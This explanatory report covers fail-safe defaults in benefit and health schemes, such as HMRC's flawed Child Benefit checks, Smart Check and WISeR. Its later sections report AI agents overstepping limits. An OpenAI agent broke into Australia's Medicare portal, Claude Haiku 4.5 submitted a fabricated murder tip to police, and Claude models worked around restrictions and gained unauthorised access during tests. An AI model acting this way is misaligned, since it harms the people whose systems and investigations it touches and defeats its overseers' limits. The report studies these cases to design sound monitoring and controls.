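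The travel data had known gaps. The UK doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving, so the Home Office relied mainly on details that carriers submit before a journey. Someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute could still appear to have left. The pilot and the first rollout also used only flight data. If a family flew to Spain and came home by ferry, the records showed them leaving but not returning. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

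HMRC tested the scheme on a random sample of 200,000 claimants between March and December 2024. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death, and another 527 because tax records showed the claimant was still working in the UK. These records come from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct income tax from wages.

HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments. A cross-government board that oversees data sharing recommended a wider rollout.

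### What changed after the pilot

The rollout used a different process from the one HMRC had tested. At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move the employment check to the end of the enquiry. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, another benefit, but they weren't available in time. It brought in temporary staff instead and judged the check too complicated for them. As a result of the move, people with UK jobs lost their payments before anyone looked at their tax records.

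HMRC reintroduced a simpler version of the check at the end of October and trained the new staff to use it. By mid-November, the staff had cleared 5,327 people. The simpler check was less thorough and favoured the claimant, but HMRC could probably have taught it to the same staff before the rollout.

The workshop also lengthened the letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Some people who move there keep their entitlement under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them. The new letter had 14 pages and more than 70 questions. HMRC sent it to everyone who had travelled to those countries, a group it believes was the majority, without testing the form or consulting its own customer service specialists.

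The third change, which nobody planned, was that the Home Office searched the previous five years of travel records instead of the 12 months it had searched in the pilot. A couple who spent 2021 in Australia and had a baby in Britain in 2024 could now come under suspicion for an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as before. Monitoring that share for drift would not have caught the error, but it would have taken only one line of code to check the file for absences older than 12 months.

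| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July |
| Travel data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Employment check | Before the enquiry | After suspension | Before the enquiry |
| Payments | Stop at once | Stop at once | Continue for at least a month |
| First form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages, 73 questions for most people | 6 pages, 15 questions |

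Missing records of return journeys were a particular problem in Northern Ireland, where many people use Dublin Airport and cross the land border by road. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found that 744 of the claimants (90%) were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

An HMRC director told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, too few to reveal the problem (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). That explanation is doubtful, because about 55 of the 140 would have been eligible, give or take 12, if they had matched the pilot's overall result, compared with 126 at the rate HMRC later found. The pilot's employment check would have removed some eligible people first, but a difference near that size should have been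 visible to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately.

HMRC had put no single senior official in charge of the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. HMRC didn't tell the data-sharing board about the changes before the board gave its final approval, and the rules didn't clearly require it to. The board approved the data sharing and left the treatment of claimants to HMRC.

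### How many eligible families lost payments

Official figures for the number of eligible claimants range from over 8,000 to over 17,000, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17,048 (71%) | January 2026 | Payments HMRC said it had resumed |
| Over 8,000 | June 2026 | Apparently only people who proved their eligibility in an enquiry |
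| 14,156 (59%) | June 2026 | Those people plus the 5,327 cleared by the employment check |
| About 14,400 (61%) | September 2026 | Both groups, after further decisions |

HMRC later found that the highest figure wrongly included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises an earlier letter from Marks.

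The lowest figure, from the National Audit Office's press release, seems to refer to the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry. The total should also include the 5,327 people cleared by the employment check, because they had lost their payments too. The best available figure is therefore about 14,400, and it may rise slightly as HMRC settles the last cases.

HMRC confirmed 54% of matches as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. Both percentages include people cleared by the employment check, whenever it took place, so moving the check can't directly explain the fall. HMRC thinks the percentage fell because it began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, some people who had left the country may have kept their payments. The longer search period may also have matched more people who had long since returned.

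The ineligible group may also include some people who were entitled, because HMRC ends the payments of anyone who doesn't reply. According to Dunton, Marks told MPs in January that about 5,600 claimants hadn't replied and that HMRC treated them as having left the country. Some may have moved house within the UK or given up on the form.

Later reviews reversed some of these decisions. A minister said that 933 people in the pilot were eligible (Parallel Parliament, *Child Benefit*), but the figure has since risen to 1,411. About 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal (The Detail, *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*).

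Early results had the opposite bias, because people who are still in the country tend to answer first. In the corrected figures that Marks gave the committee, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible. By the end of February, when HMRC had closed most of the unanswered cases, the share was 41%. The remedy, as with a sepsis alarm judged too early, is to wait until nearly all the cases have closed.

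### Who loses money when the agency suspends first or asks first

For every 100 matches in the 2025 rollout, 22 people had UK jobs, 37 proved their eligibility in another way, 38 were ineligible and 3 were still waiting for a decision in April 2026. The table compares three procedures applied to the same 100 people.

| Procedure | Eligible people who lose payments at once | Ineligible people who keep payments for at least another month |
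|---|---|---|
| Suspend first, check employment later | 59 | 0 |
| Check employment, then suspend | 37 | 0 |
| Check employment, then ask | 0 | 38 |

HMRC used the first procedure in 2025. Checking employment before suspending anyone would have protected 22 of the 59 eligible people, and asking people first would have protected the other 37 for at least a month.

Even if HMRC contacts people before suspending their payments, some eligible people will still lose money if they miss the deadline to reply. If one in five of the 37 didn't reply within a month, HMRC would suspend payments to about 7 of them. It would then give them another month to send evidence before deciding whether to end their entitlement. Phone or text reminders could reduce the number of suspensions, and HMRC used both when it restarted the scheme.

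Asking first costs money because ineligible people receive payments for longer. At 2026–27 rates, Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. A family with the average of 1.7 children gets about £39.50 a week, or £172 a month. Paying 38 ineligible families for one more month would cost about £6,500, which HMRC can try to recover.

Under suspend-first, the 59 eligible families would go without about £14,000 in total if their payments stopped for six weeks. They would get it back later, but they might need it for food or rent before then. The six weeks is an assumption, since HMRC couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long reinstatement took on average. HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by the middle of November and 93% by the end of December.

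Across the whole rollout, giving the roughly 9,300 ineligible claimants a month's notice would have cost about £1.6 million, less than 3% of the £60 million HMRC says the rollout saved. That seems a small amount to spend to spare thousands of eligible families a sudden loss of income.

HMRC said it suspended payments immediately because it already did so in similar small schemes and because most people suspended in the pilot had been found ineligible. But a 61% hit rate still means 39 of every 100 suspensions affect someone who is entitled. As with Chow's rule, the right threshold for acting depends on how much a mistake harms the claimant as well as how often flags are correct.

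### Restarting with fewer cases

HMRC resumed the scheme in March 2026. By default, it now asks claimants first and gives them a month to reply before suspending payments. Claimants need bank statements and travel bookings, but no longer need letters from a school or a doctor. Since April they have been able to send documents online. Only people who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement get the long questionnaire, as a second step.

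Other changes keep eligible people out of the process. HMRC checks employment first and excludes cases where the child was born after the absence. The Home Office now includes ferry and rail journeys in its matching. HMRC also excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic of Ireland. It initially excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled elsewhere, but included them again in April because they were ineligible about as often as people in the rest of the UK.

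HMRC also capped new enquiries at 50 a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April. A cap limits how many people a hidden fault can harm before anyone notices it. If an agency opens n cases a week, takes w weeks to discover the fault and wrongly affects a share e of the people in those cases, the number harmed is n × w × e.

In 2025, the problems became apparent in the twelfth week of the rollout. By the end of that week, HMRC had opened about 18,200 enquiries. At the rollout's overall rate, about 10,700 of those claimants were eligible. With a cap of 50 enquiries a week, about 350 eligible claimants would have faced an enquiry by then.

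HMRC started slowly, opening 200 to 400 new enquiries in most of the first seven weeks. It then raised the number to 1,438 in the week of 15 September without formally reviewing the first results. It kept increasing the number even after the problems had come to light, reaching a peak of 5,240 in the week of 20 October. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of that month.

A cap can also delay the discovery of a fault, because fewer affected people means fewer complaints. In 2025, HMRC had relied heavily on calls from claimants to learn that something was wrong. During the restart, a separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters. These checks can find a fault among 50 people, even if it wouldn't cause a noticeable rise in calls.

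The cap should stay in place until the first cases have finished, including those of people who don't reply. Under the new rules, a claimant who doesn't reply has two months before a final decision, but HMRC doubled the cap after about six weeks, before it could have seen how those cases ended. The risk was small at 100 enquiries a week, but an agency that planned to go straight to thousands would need to wait longer.

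According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. He cites the rise from 39% in the first rollout as evidence that the new process works better. But the new figure leaves out people with UK jobs, because HMRC now removes them first. Removing them from the first rollout's figures too raises its rate to 49%, so the employment check could explain the whole improvement so far. The final rate may differ, since five-sixths of the new cases were still open.

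### HMRC's case for the scheme

HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in Child Benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, and that unreported moves abroad are among the main causes. It considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly, as an alternative to flagging claimants. That would mean contacting millions of people to find a small minority, and some eligible families would fail to reply to those letters too. HMRC judged that flagged claimants would face only a small administrative burden by comparison. This fairly described filling in a short form, but it left out the loss of income while HMRC reviewed the form.

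The £60 million in savings from the first rollout comes to about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or roughly three years of payments to an average family. The total therefore can't all have been saved in the first year, and it depends on assumptions such as how long the payments would otherwise have continued.

HMRC expected the scheme to save £366 million over five years. Including some smaller checks, the projected saving was £389 million at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The government usually expects at least 3 to 1 from work of this kind. Marks now expects lower savings, but even half the original amount would return about 7 to 1 if costs stayed the same. To recover some of the shortfall, HMRC is considering using a longer search period again, this time checking that the absence didn't come before the Child Benefit award.

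The mistakes also reduced the savings. HMRC had expected £128 million from the first year, but it stopped opening enquiries for about four months and had to move staff to repair the cases already opened. A slower start with the employment check in place might have saved more.

HMRC points to low complaint numbers and low compensation, but these are not good measures of harm. By April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in total to 51 people, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation. The complaint figures covered all Child Benefit checks. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, nearly one for each person whose payments it had suspended. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC monitor claimants' experience alongside the money saved. It also says that the episode should not deter HMRC from trying new ways to find fraud.

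### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government ran a pilot to decide whether to use Smart Check, a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications by how much they seemed to need investigation. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, but not nationality or gender. A high score sent the application to a person for investigation rather than rejecting it.

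Leaving out nationality didn't prevent bias, because other characteristics can carry similar information. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together in 2025 and found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The city reduced the difference by giving some past cases more weight in the training data.

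In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias returned in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more equally, and it dropped the model when the pilot achieved neither.

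Amsterdam's pilot shows why tests on past cases aren't enough. The correction had worked on old data, but the people who applied during the pilot were different from those in that data. The city was also prepared to treat the pilot's results as a failure. HMRC's pilot gave useful results too, but it tested a process with an employment check and a short form, and HMRC then rolled out a process with neither.

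### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In the US, a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) uses AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. It began in January 2026 in six states and is due to run for six years. These treatments include nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and some steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can either ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Doctors who treat first risk not being paid, so many patients have to wait for approval.

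The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, defends the pilot as a way to protect patients from useless or harmful procedures and taxpayers from waste. It says Medicare's coverage rules haven't changed and that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request. Emergency services are exempt, and doctors with a good record of approvals may be able to skip the review.

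Having a clinician approve every refusal guards against some of the AI's errors, provided the clinician doesn't simply repeat its recommendation. It doesn't help a patient whose treatment is late because a form is missing or a request is stuck in a queue, and later approval can't undo weeks of pain the way arrears can repay withheld money. Whatever the eventual decision, the need for approval harmed Bill Curry, the Oklahoma farmer who spent ten hours on the road for one injection.

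The companies that run the reviews also earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they stop a payment. CMS adjusts their pay for the quality of their work, which weakens the incentive to refuse too many payments but doesn't remove it. To judge the pilot, CMS would need to count treatments that were delayed and later approved, since these are comparable to the cases where HMRC suspended benefits for eligible families.

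### Keeping payments going during a cyberattack

A benefits agency also needs a default for when its own systems fail. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, had to use one in 2026. It detected a cyberattack on the evening of Thursday 26 November, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). In a notice the next morning, DWP (2026) said it had taken some online services offline as a precaution and that regular payments would continue as normal.

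Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs the attackers had used AI, but he didn't explain how. For claimants, it mattered more whether DWP could pay them while its websites were down. DWP normally makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion, according to *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, Bureau of AI's summary of a Guardian report.

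Payments largely continued, which is a good example of graceful degradation. The first day was an easy test because DWP had sent Friday's payments earlier in the week, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a timeline of press coverage. But payments kept going out while the online service for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, stayed down until 2 December.

Bureau of AI notes that some claimants reported missed or late payments, but their number is unknown. An MP asked how many payments DWP had missed each day, and the reply in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gives no figure. If only one payment in a thousand had failed, 2,500 people a day would have gone without money.

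The fallback worked less well for people who weren't yet receiving benefits. DWP moved 600 extra staff to its phone lines and allowed people to backdate most claims to the day they had first tried to apply. Backdating eventually makes up the missed money but doesn't provide it that week. According to *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, guidance from the British charity Citizens Advice, three disability benefits can't be backdated, so anyone who wanted one had to get through by phone.

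Continuing to pay could also leave claimants in debt to DWP, because those who couldn't report a new job or higher earnings online might be paid too much. The department told claimants it wouldn't penalise them for anything the attack had prevented them from doing. Citizens Advice suggested phoning in changes and keeping a note of each call. An agency could go further and decide in advance not to reclaim small overpayments caused by its own outage.

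After Universal Credit returned, DWP warned that access might still come and go (Peters, 2026, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*). Restoring services one at a time limits the damage if the first one fails again, much as HMRC's cap did.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. A model like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk. The Act would not apply to HMRC's scheme, because the UK has left the EU and the Act doesn't generally cover software that only follows rules written by people.

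Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

HMRC's experience suggests that this kind of oversight can be formally in place and still fail. HMRC told the National Audit Office that a person made each decision to suspend payments and that nothing was automated. But those staff worked without the employment check, so they had no good way to tell which flags were wrong. Reviewers need information that the system didn't use and enough time to look at it.

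An agency that can stop a system also needs a plan for the people the system has already affected. When HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025, about 20,800 were still open. Stopping didn't restart anyone's payments, so HMRC then checked tax records and reinstated people automatically.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act doesn't require these plans. Neither article has a rule on whether an agency should keep paying a claimant while it investigates, so an agency could comply with both and still suspend payments before investigating.

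The EU has postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities use before the rules take effect have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

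## AI agents that act on real systems

An *AI agent* carries out a sequence of actions, such as using websites or sending payments, with little step-by-step direction. Its mistakes can therefore take effect before anyone reads its output. In 2026 several agents carried on when a restriction or an instruction should have stopped them. Two of them acted on government systems, one in Australia and one in Philadelphia. In both cases, the system's operators learned of it from the developer more than eleven weeks later.

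### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia's Medicare is a public health insurance scheme run by a government agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach of Medicare's statistics portal from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

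The agent should have stopped after it failed to get the data from the institute, because that failure had already shown that the data wasn't public. A human researcher would normally have reported what was available or asked for access.

The known harm was small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or of deleted data. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). But three other government systems may have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

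OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

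### The false murder tip

Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form as someone who might know something about a real case and submitted it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

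The tip form was open to anyone, so the agent didn't have to bypass any access controls, but it should have stopped before submitting the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the tip was a made-up eyewitness account. The instruction not to submit anything destructive left the model to judge what counted as destructive. A false witness statement can mislead a murder investigation even though it deletes nothing.

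The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This was lucky, since spam filters aren't designed to detect false tips. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
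|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| The developer had found out | By 12 August (54 days) | 28 September (72 days) |
| The developer told those affected | 10 September (83 days) | 7 October (81 days) |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on US government websites, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or accessed data it should have left alone. The company says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

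Both incidents show how long an agent's mistake can go unnoticed. The developers took weeks to find the errors even though they had complete logs, and neither agency had noticed anything. Neither incident gives a failure rate for the agents that a hospital or bank might buy, because both happened during the developers' own testing or training.

### Why stopping is harder for an agent

A classifier that abstains on a scan leaves the patient and the scan as they were. An agent may already have changed something by the time it meets a problem, and it has many more chances to go wrong. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, provided the earlier steps were right. The chance that it completes 20 steps without an error is

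$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82,$$

so about 18 tasks in 100 go wrong somewhere. With 100 steps, only 37% would be free of errors. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks correctly, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

The 82% figure holds only if errors are independent, and in practice they may cluster. If one task in 100 went wrong at every step and the other 99 never did, the average step would still be 99% reliable, but 99% of tasks would succeed. A team therefore has to measure success on whole tasks rather than infer it from the reliability of single steps.

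Checking each step helps a lot if the agent can still repair the errors found. A check that catches four out of five errors cuts the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.2% and raises the success rate over 20 steps to 96%. But false alarms also build up. If the check wrongly stops the agent at 2% of steps, it will interrupt a third of 20-step tasks. A threshold that suits a classifier, which makes one decision per case, may make an agent unusable.

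A half-finished task can be worse than one the agent never started. Suppose an agent moves a claimant from one benefit to another by closing the old claim and then opening a new one. If it stops between the two steps, the claimant has no income. Opening the new claim first, with its payments on hold, removes that danger.

Within a single database, engineers can group several changes into a *transaction*, which either goes through completely or leaves everything as it was. This rarely works across organisations. A benefits agency can't group a change to its own records with a bank payment in one transaction, so it needs a way to reverse each step separately.

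### Actions that can and can't be undone

The most useful way to sort an agent's actions is by whether someone can reverse them, and how soon.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Yes, since nobody has received it | None needed |
| Changing an address in a record | Yes, if the system keeps the old one | Log the change and test the undo procedure |
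| Sending a payment | Reliably only before the bank releases it | Delay it, and require approval above a limit |
| Reading confidential files | No | Give no access unless the task needs it |
| Giving a statement to the police | Not fully, since detectives may act on it before a correction | A person reads the exact text first |

Reading a file can do harm even though it changes nothing, because nobody can undo the disclosure of its contents. This matters for research tasks like the one OpenAI set, where the obvious precaution is to let the agent read but not write.

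Chow's rule also applies to deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation. Suppose a review again costs 2 and an action has a 1% chance of being wrong. If staff can undo a mistake at a cost of 20, the expected loss is 0.2, so asking first would waste money. If the mistake is permanent and costs 5,000, the expected loss is 50, so the agent should always ask.

Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose, because reviewers would probably stop reading the requests. The Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them was in effect asked to confirm too much at once. An approval request should concern one action and show exactly what will happen, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, because a reviewer learns almost nothing from a prompt like "Allow the agent to continue?"

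Undo procedures need as much testing as the actions they reverse. Before release, the team can have the agent make each type of change in a copy of the system, reverse it, and check that nothing is left over. A short delay before anything leaves the organisation also helps, because an email held for ten minutes can still be cancelled during that time.

Staff should also know when undoing an agent's action will no longer reverse its effects. Restoring a cancelled prescription takes seconds, but the patient will still have missed any doses due in the meantime.

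### Permissions, and what to do at a block

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. OpenAI's agent needed to read public statistics, so its developers could have given it a list of permitted sites and a tool that only downloads published files. Anthropic's agent could have worked on copies of web pages, where pressing "submit" sends nothing. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic ended live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents.

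Ordinary software should enforce the limits on an agent's actions. An instruction to the model relies on its judgement when that judgement may be failing, but a program that blocks the agent from sending forms works whatever the model has concluded.

The agent also needs a rule for what to do when it is blocked. It can reasonably retry when a page fails to load, since that is a fault, but it should stop and report a demand for a password or a fee, since that is usually a decision by the site's owner. The program that carries the agent's requests can suspend the task after the first refusal, so that the rule holds even if the model would keep trying. This will sometimes stop an agent at a trivial obstacle, such as an expired login that a colleague could renew in a minute, but that seems acceptable where the next attempt could be a break-in.

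Training can also encourage agents to work around blocks. If developers score an agent only on whether it finishes a task, it gets no credit for stopping at a block and may get full credit for a workaround. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Fortune.

### Logs that someone reads

A log helps only if someone or something searches it for the right problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

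Anthropic found three of the four cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company discovered the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

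People couldn't practically have done that review, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. But a reviewing model similar to the agent may overlook the same things the agent did, just as five networks could agree on a wrong reading of a head scan.

Anthropic published those results on 9 September and found the police tip on the 28th. The search concerned unauthorised access, so the tip may have been outside its scope or too minor to count. Results from a search for one kind of misconduct shouldn't reassure anyone about other kinds.

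A hospital or benefits agency has far fewer runs to check. Within a day or two, staff could read every run in which the agent met a refusal or took an irreversible action, plus a random sample of the rest. They also need a contact at each outside organisation the agent deals with. OpenAI's warning sat in a public inbox, and Knight Capital's staff had ignored 97 emails about the fault that nearly ruined the firm.

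Monitoring can also happen before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles the Simplex pattern, where the backup is to stop and call someone. The classifier might not have caught the police tip, because the agent was supposed to be using the web, where filling in a form is ordinary.

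Banks are experimenting with similar monitors. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system that flags agents about to do something risky.

### What US banks changed in November 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened controls on their own AI agents, according to *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. They did so mainly because an OpenAI model had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Banks were already blocking outside companies' agents from making transactions in customers' accounts.

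Banks are introducing controls that limit what agents can access. They are separating agents from critical systems, restricting agents' credentials, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach. They are also bringing agents into their existing identity and access systems and isolating test environments from daily operations. Isolating test environments addresses the weakness behind Anthropic's four security incidents, in which a test had an unintended connection.

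Some banks also limit how long an agent can keep working. A shorter run has fewer chances to go wrong, as in the 20-step calculation, and a person looks at the result sooner. But the limit has to leave time to finish or reverse a task, or it will cause half-finished work.

One source said banks are preparing backup plans to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. A kill switch is of little use if staff hesitate to press it because they have no other way to do the agent's work.

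The report relies on unnamed sources and gives no figures, so it's unclear how many banks have made each change or how well the controls work. It also doesn't mention approval before irreversible actions or tested undo procedures. Both safeguards would matter as much as narrow access for a bank that lets agents make payments.

### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

Organisations rarely let an agent work entirely alone, so the agent's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is ready for use. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the agent and its human reviewers as a single system. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

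In the simplest form, the agent completes each case and states its confidence, and a person reviews the results that fall below a threshold. Let c be the coverage, a the agent's success rate on the cases it keeps and a_h the reviewers' success rate on the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h.$$

The team splits its test cases into two groups, uses the first to find the cheapest threshold that meets a target for R, and then tests that threshold unchanged on the second. The arrangement qualifies only if a *lower confidence bound* on R, a cautious estimate that allows for luck in the sample, reaches the target. If the arrangement fails, the team is not allowed to adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases.

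For example, suppose an agent keeps 70% of cases and gets 90% of them right, and reviewers get 95% of the rest right. Then R is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 91.5%, which is above a target of 90%. But with 100 held-out cases, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 87%, so the arrangement fails. With 1,000 cases and the same results, the bound is 90.2% and it passes.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. Each agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or say that the data were missing or medically ambiguous.

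| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share needing human review to qualify at 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two systems would look the same on a leaderboard, but a hospital using GPT-5.4 would have to review 96 more audits per 1,000 than one using Sonnet 5. The two make about the same number of errors, so the gap is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence is better at identifying its wrong answers, although chance may account for part of it.

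The 76% target is modest. An arrangement that only just met it would still get almost one audit in four wrong, even after clinicians had reviewed three or four cases in ten. Sending perfect reviewers a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases would give about 81% accuracy, so the target leaves some room for reviewers' mistakes and chance.

READY is weakest when nobody has measured the reviewers' success rate, because it lets the team assume a rate and report the lowest value at which the arrangement would still qualify. In the example with 1,000 cases, that value is about 94.4%. The respiratory failure experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt such assumptions, because clinicians were 7 points less accurate when the model deferred than when they worked without AI. If the reviewers' rate fell from 95% to 88%, R would be 89.4% and the arrangement would miss its target. A hospital should therefore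 measure reviewers' success rate on cases the agent has handed over.

Under READY, a team can also require a correct procedure as well as a correct result, so an agent that obtained the right figures by breaking into a portal would fail. The team can set a separate limit on the worst outcomes too. This matters when a few mistakes cause most of the harm, because R counts a misspelt name and a payment to the wrong person as one failure each.

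The agents in the audit study only read records and wrote a verdict, so a reviewer could look at the result before anything happened. The study didn't test actions on outside systems, such as submitting a form, where review after the work is done comes too late. Chatrath and colleagues extend the method to approvals during a task, but the team then can't reuse saved runs to compare policies. If a reviewer rejects step 5, every later step changes, so the team has to run or simulate the whole task again under each policy.

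### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah chose to have an AI system's first real cases reviewed rather than rely only on tests before release. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. Under the announced plan, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue renewals in that class without them. The plan covered about 190 common medicines and excluded pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

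Starting with renewals is sensible because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and the exclusions remove some of the medicines most open to misuse. Real patients may also present problems that a test set lacks. But 250 cases are too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if physicians found no mistakes in them, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. Physicians who see the system's decision before making their own may also miss some of its mistakes, so a clean record could partly reflect automation bias.

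Following READY's rules could improve a scheme like this. The state could set the acceptable error rate before the first renewal, have physicians decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's answer, and restart the count whenever the company changes the model. It could also keep reviewing a small random sample after the first 250 to catch problems that develop later.

The default action for doubtful renewals also needs care. A pharmacist can stop a wrong renewal before handing over the medicine, but nobody can undo a dose the patient has taken. Refusing every doubtful renewal isn't safe either, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may come to harm while waiting for an appointment. A doubtful case should go to a physician who can answer before the patient's supply runs out.
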